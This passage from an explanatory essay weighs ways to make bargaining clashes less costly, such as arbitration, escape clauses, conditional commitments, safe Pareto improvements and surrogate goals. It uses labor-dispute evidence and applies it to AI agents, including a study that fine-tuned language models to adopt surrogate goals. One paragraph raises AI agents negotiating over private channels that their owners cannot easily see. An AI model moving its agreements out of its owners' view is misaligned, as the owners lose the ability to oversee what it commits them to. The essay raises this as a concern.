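Evidence from Canada gives little reason to expect a large effect from compulsory conciliation. Some provinces required unions and employers to meet a government conciliator before a strike. Cramton and colleagues estimated that this reduced the share of negotiations with a strike by 1.5 percentage points, or 3.7 points if a conciliation board also made public recommendations. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that bargainers may already seek help when they expect it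 to work, so requiring it adds little.

### Binding arbitration

An arbitrator can impose a settlement, so the two sides no longer risk losing everything in an impasse. *Collective Bargaining and Compulsory Arbitration* examined strikes in 2,998 municipal police departments. Among states that required cities to bargain with their police, those with compulsory arbitration had significantly fewer strikes.

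States that adopt arbitration may differ in other ways, but broader evidence also suggests that having some procedure for resolving disputes helps. In *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, Currie and McConnell studied a large national sample of state and local government contracts and found that strikes were most costly where the law provided no explicit procedure.

An arbitrator who splits the difference gives each side a reason to exaggerate. In *final-offer arbitration*, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. Suppose a firm offers a 2 percent raise, and the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6 percent. The table shows the average raise the union can expect.

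| Union asks for | Arbitrator splits the difference | Arbitrator picks the offer closer to their own view |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 8% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% |

Final-offer arbitration makes extreme demands unprofitable, but it doesn't make the two sides agree. In this example, the union does best by asking for 6 percent and the firm by offering 2. The gap between their offers would be wider if the arbitrator were less predictable.

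AI agents could let a program arbitrate. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes such a program for agents that choose to delegate their decisions. Each agent tells the program what it would have done. The program calculates what every agent would have received, then looks for the joint action with the highest total payoff that leaves no delegating agent worse off. In simulations with learning agents, total payoffs were higher with the program than in the original games.

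In the game of chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, suppose both drivers tell the program that they would go straight. Without the program they would crash and get 0 each, so it makes them both swerve, and each gets 6. Each driver therefore does better by saying "straight", whatever the other says. It earns 7 instead of 6 if the other says "swerve", and 6 instead of 2 if the other says "straight". If both said "straight" and the program then stopped working, they would crash.

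An arbitrator needs authority before the parties bind themselves, because two agents that have already made irrevocable demands can't obey a ruling unless their commitments include an exception for it. Agents may also race to decide who the arbitrator is or which standard of fairness it applies.

### Private channels and ways to retreat

A private channel lets a leader concede without an audience, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey. It can also help a leader explain an accident before the other side reacts. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used its hotline to Moscow, set up in 1963, to tell the Soviets that warplanes heading toward the fighting were going to investigate an attack on an American ship.

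Nobody can say how many wars such a line has prevented, because there is no comparable set of crises without one.

AI agents could easily have private channels, and conceding in private would do less damage to their reputations with other rivals. However, private channels would also make it harder for their owners to see what they were agreeing to. The agents could show their owners the messages and hide them only from other competitors, but the competitor they were negotiating with would then have to trust the owners to keep them secret.

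An escape clause lets a party reconsider without breaking its word. Some Canadian provinces allowed unions and firms to agree that either side could reopen parts of a contract before it expired, sometimes with a right to strike. Cramton and colleagues found that strikes during contract renewals were about 6 percentage points less common where the law allowed this, although the estimate was only marginally significant. In a larger sample, strikes were about 28 percent shorter. The savings came to roughly C$0.8 million per negotiation, with no clear effect on wages.

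A contract that either side can reopen is less risky, so both have less reason to fight over its terms. But not every reopening provision reduced strikes. Strikes were about 5 percentage points more common where the law let unions reopen a contract because of new technology, and an earlier study covering fewer years found that general reopening clauses did not reduce strikes.

An AI agent's escape clause could specify a date for reconsidering a commitment or an event that would cancel it. The agent could prevent a rival from triggering the clause on purpose by choosing only events the rival can't influence, but then the clause might not apply when a clash happened.

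### Commitments that depend on the other side

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 survey by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, classifies commitments by whether one party makes them alone or several make them together, and by whether they are conditional. Here is how the categories might apply to the game of chicken:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **One driver** | "I will go straight." | "I will go straight unless you have thrown out your wheel." |
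| **Both drivers** | "We will both swerve." | "We will both swerve unless one of us has right of way." |

In the classic commitment race, each driver commits unconditionally and alone. A conditional commitment can prevent a crash if the other driver's commitment is visible in time. Computer programs have an advantage because they can read each other before acting, even when their owners submit them at the same moment.

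Suppose two owners are again dividing 100 units, and each can submit one of two programs. The "hard" program always demands 60. The "flexible" program reads its opponent's code, takes 40 if the opponent is hard, and splits evenly if the opponent is also flexible.

| | Second program is hard | Second program is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First program is hard** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **First program is flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

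One flexible program is enough to avoid a clash. But choosing a program is another game of chicken, because each owner would like to submit a hard program against a flexible one. An owner who thinks there is more than an 80 percent chance that the other program is flexible does better with a hard one. If both owners think this, both submit hard programs and get nothing, even though the programs can read each other perfectly.

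*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes adding a renegotiation step. Its example is two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first assistant's owner prefers slot 1 and the second's prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet. Each assistant first works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If those instructions would lead them to choose different slots, and both assistants name slot 3 as the fallback, they switch to slot 3. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

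DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that even an owner who worries about looking weak has no reason to avoid renegotiation if the owner is sure that rivals won't punish a program merely for including a renegotiation step. Under similar assumptions, an owner loses nothing by being willing to accept a fallback that gives each side as much as its own worst efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without hurting the other.) An owner who is willing to accept a fallback that gives both sides more than this might miss out on a better deal.

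In the 100-unit example, the worst efficient outcome in the table gives an owner 40 units. Two hard programs with suitable renegotiation steps would therefore get at least 40 each instead of nothing. But if the owners could choose any split, including 100 to 0, the worst efficient outcome would be zero, so the renegotiation steps would guarantee nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that rational players can fail to get more than the guaranteed minimum.

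The proofs also assume that programs can read each other accurately, which even the best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could not do.

### Making a clash less costly

Renegotiation is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties play a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. The parties only have to replace the outcomes that are bad for both, which they can do without agreeing on who would have won.

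*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. Normally both countries would also send an army, so there would be war if both demanded the desert. Instead, they agree to send no armies but tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

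The representatives therefore have the same incentives as before and should make the same choices. If each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, the results are as follows:

| What the representatives do | Chance | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | 1/16 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 3/16 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
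| Only the second demands it | 3/16 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 9/16 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Average for each country** | | **0.75** | **1.00** |

The agreement would help both countries however likely war is, because each gains 4 points if there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise. Neither gives up any bargaining power, so even a country that expects to win has no reason to refuse.

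This depends on the representatives behaving as they would have if war were possible. Suppose the first country's representative realizes that a clash is harmless and always demands the desert, while the second still demands it a quarter of the time. The first country then gets 1.75 on average and the second gets 0.25, less than the second would have expected without the agreement.

Cheating would be even worse for the side that complied. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, a country without an army gets −5 if its rival has one, compared with 1.00 if both comply. The agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a betrayal is below about 4 percent. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that the other side can check afterward, such as a promise to disarm. Checking afterward discourages cheating only if the cheater still has something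 to lose by then.

### Using payments and insurance

Agents that play for themselves, without representatives, can't simply pretend that a harmless clash is terrible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have them play a substitute game in which a clash still hurts, but less. They consider a version of chicken in which a crash costs each player 9 points. The players agree in advance to convert every payoff by halving it and adding 2.5:

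| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Because the conversion is the same for every outcome, the choices that made sense in the original game still make sense in the new one. The players choose symbolic moves that determine their real actions. If both choose "straight", for example, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. The average result is −2 points each. If only one chooses "straight", the other makes a larger concession than swerving and receives 3 points in compensation.

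Such payments aren't always enough. In another version of chicken, every outcome except a crash already gives the players the maximum combined payoff of 6 points. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the risk of a crash to an outsider. The players promise never to crash for real. If both go straight in their symbolic moves, they choose a safe outcome and pay the outsider 24 points, which leaves them with a combined −18, the same as a crash. If the outsider expects each player to go straight one time in six, the promised payment is worth two thirds of a point on average. The players can sell the promise for that amount and share the proceeds, which exactly cover what they would have lost on average from real crashes.

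Like insurance in reverse, an outsider pays the players in advance, and they pay the outsider if they clash. This would fail if the outsider could influence how they played, since the outsider profits from a clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable. But players would often have several improvements to choose from and disagree about which was best. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because they let one side take more of the gains.

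Agents could therefore race to commit to their favorite improvement. If they failed to agree on one, they would have to play the original game, with all its risks. They would be no worse off than before unless arguing delayed them or led them to make tougher commitments.

### Surrogate goals for language models

A *surrogate goal* gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. The advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, and the agent refuses such demands half the time. If Alice always carries out her threats, Bob loses $500 on average from the advertisements.

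Bob can instead make the agent care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money. Alice can threaten to burn the money, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses her demand, she burns the money and Bob loses nothing.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models this goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. They compared several methods:

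- **Prompting:** They explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three separate steps:** One prompt asked the model whether someone was threatening to burn money. A second asked it to rewrite this as an ordinary threat, and a third asked it to respond to the rewritten version. They also tried training a model specifically for the rewriting step.

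Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind. Simple prompting did much worse. One advantage of the three-step method is that the model has no information in the final step that the original threat was harmless, so it has no reason to resist more than usual.

The researchers also checked whether the models gave too much weight to money being burned when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behavior here by 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed it by slightly more than 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they couldn't.

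These results are encouraging, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. In early tests, some models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target of the threats. Nobody played Alice, who would have to believe that the agent really cared about burned money and then choose to threaten burning it.

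If the agent treats harmless and ordinary threats identically, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless kind. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement and makes an ordinary threat anyway, the agent is more likely to refuse, and Bob is more likely to be harmed.

### Which devices have the best evidence

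This ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that each device reduces losses. The top devices have mostly helped in labor disputes, where both sides could still back down, so they might do less for AI agents with irrevocable commitments.

| Rank | Device | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Binding arbitration | Fewer police strikes in states that require it | Both sides must accept it before they commit |
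| 2 | Approval by the people represented | Fewer Canadian strikes where members had to vote | Later data found no clear effect of bargaining laws on strike frequency |
| 3 | Escape clauses and private channels | Fewer strikes with some contract clauses, and cases such as Cuba | One type of clause had the opposite effect |
| 4 | Conditional commitments | Proofs and experiments with AI agents | Each side may still expect the other to give way |
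| 5 | Mediation | High settlement rates, but no reliable comparison | Most cases might have settled anyway |
| 6 | Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals | Proofs, simulations and tests of how models respond to threats | No test with real opponents on both sides |
| 7 | Delay | Little effect on strikes, mixed results in an experiment | The boomerang protocol still rewards the fastest agent |
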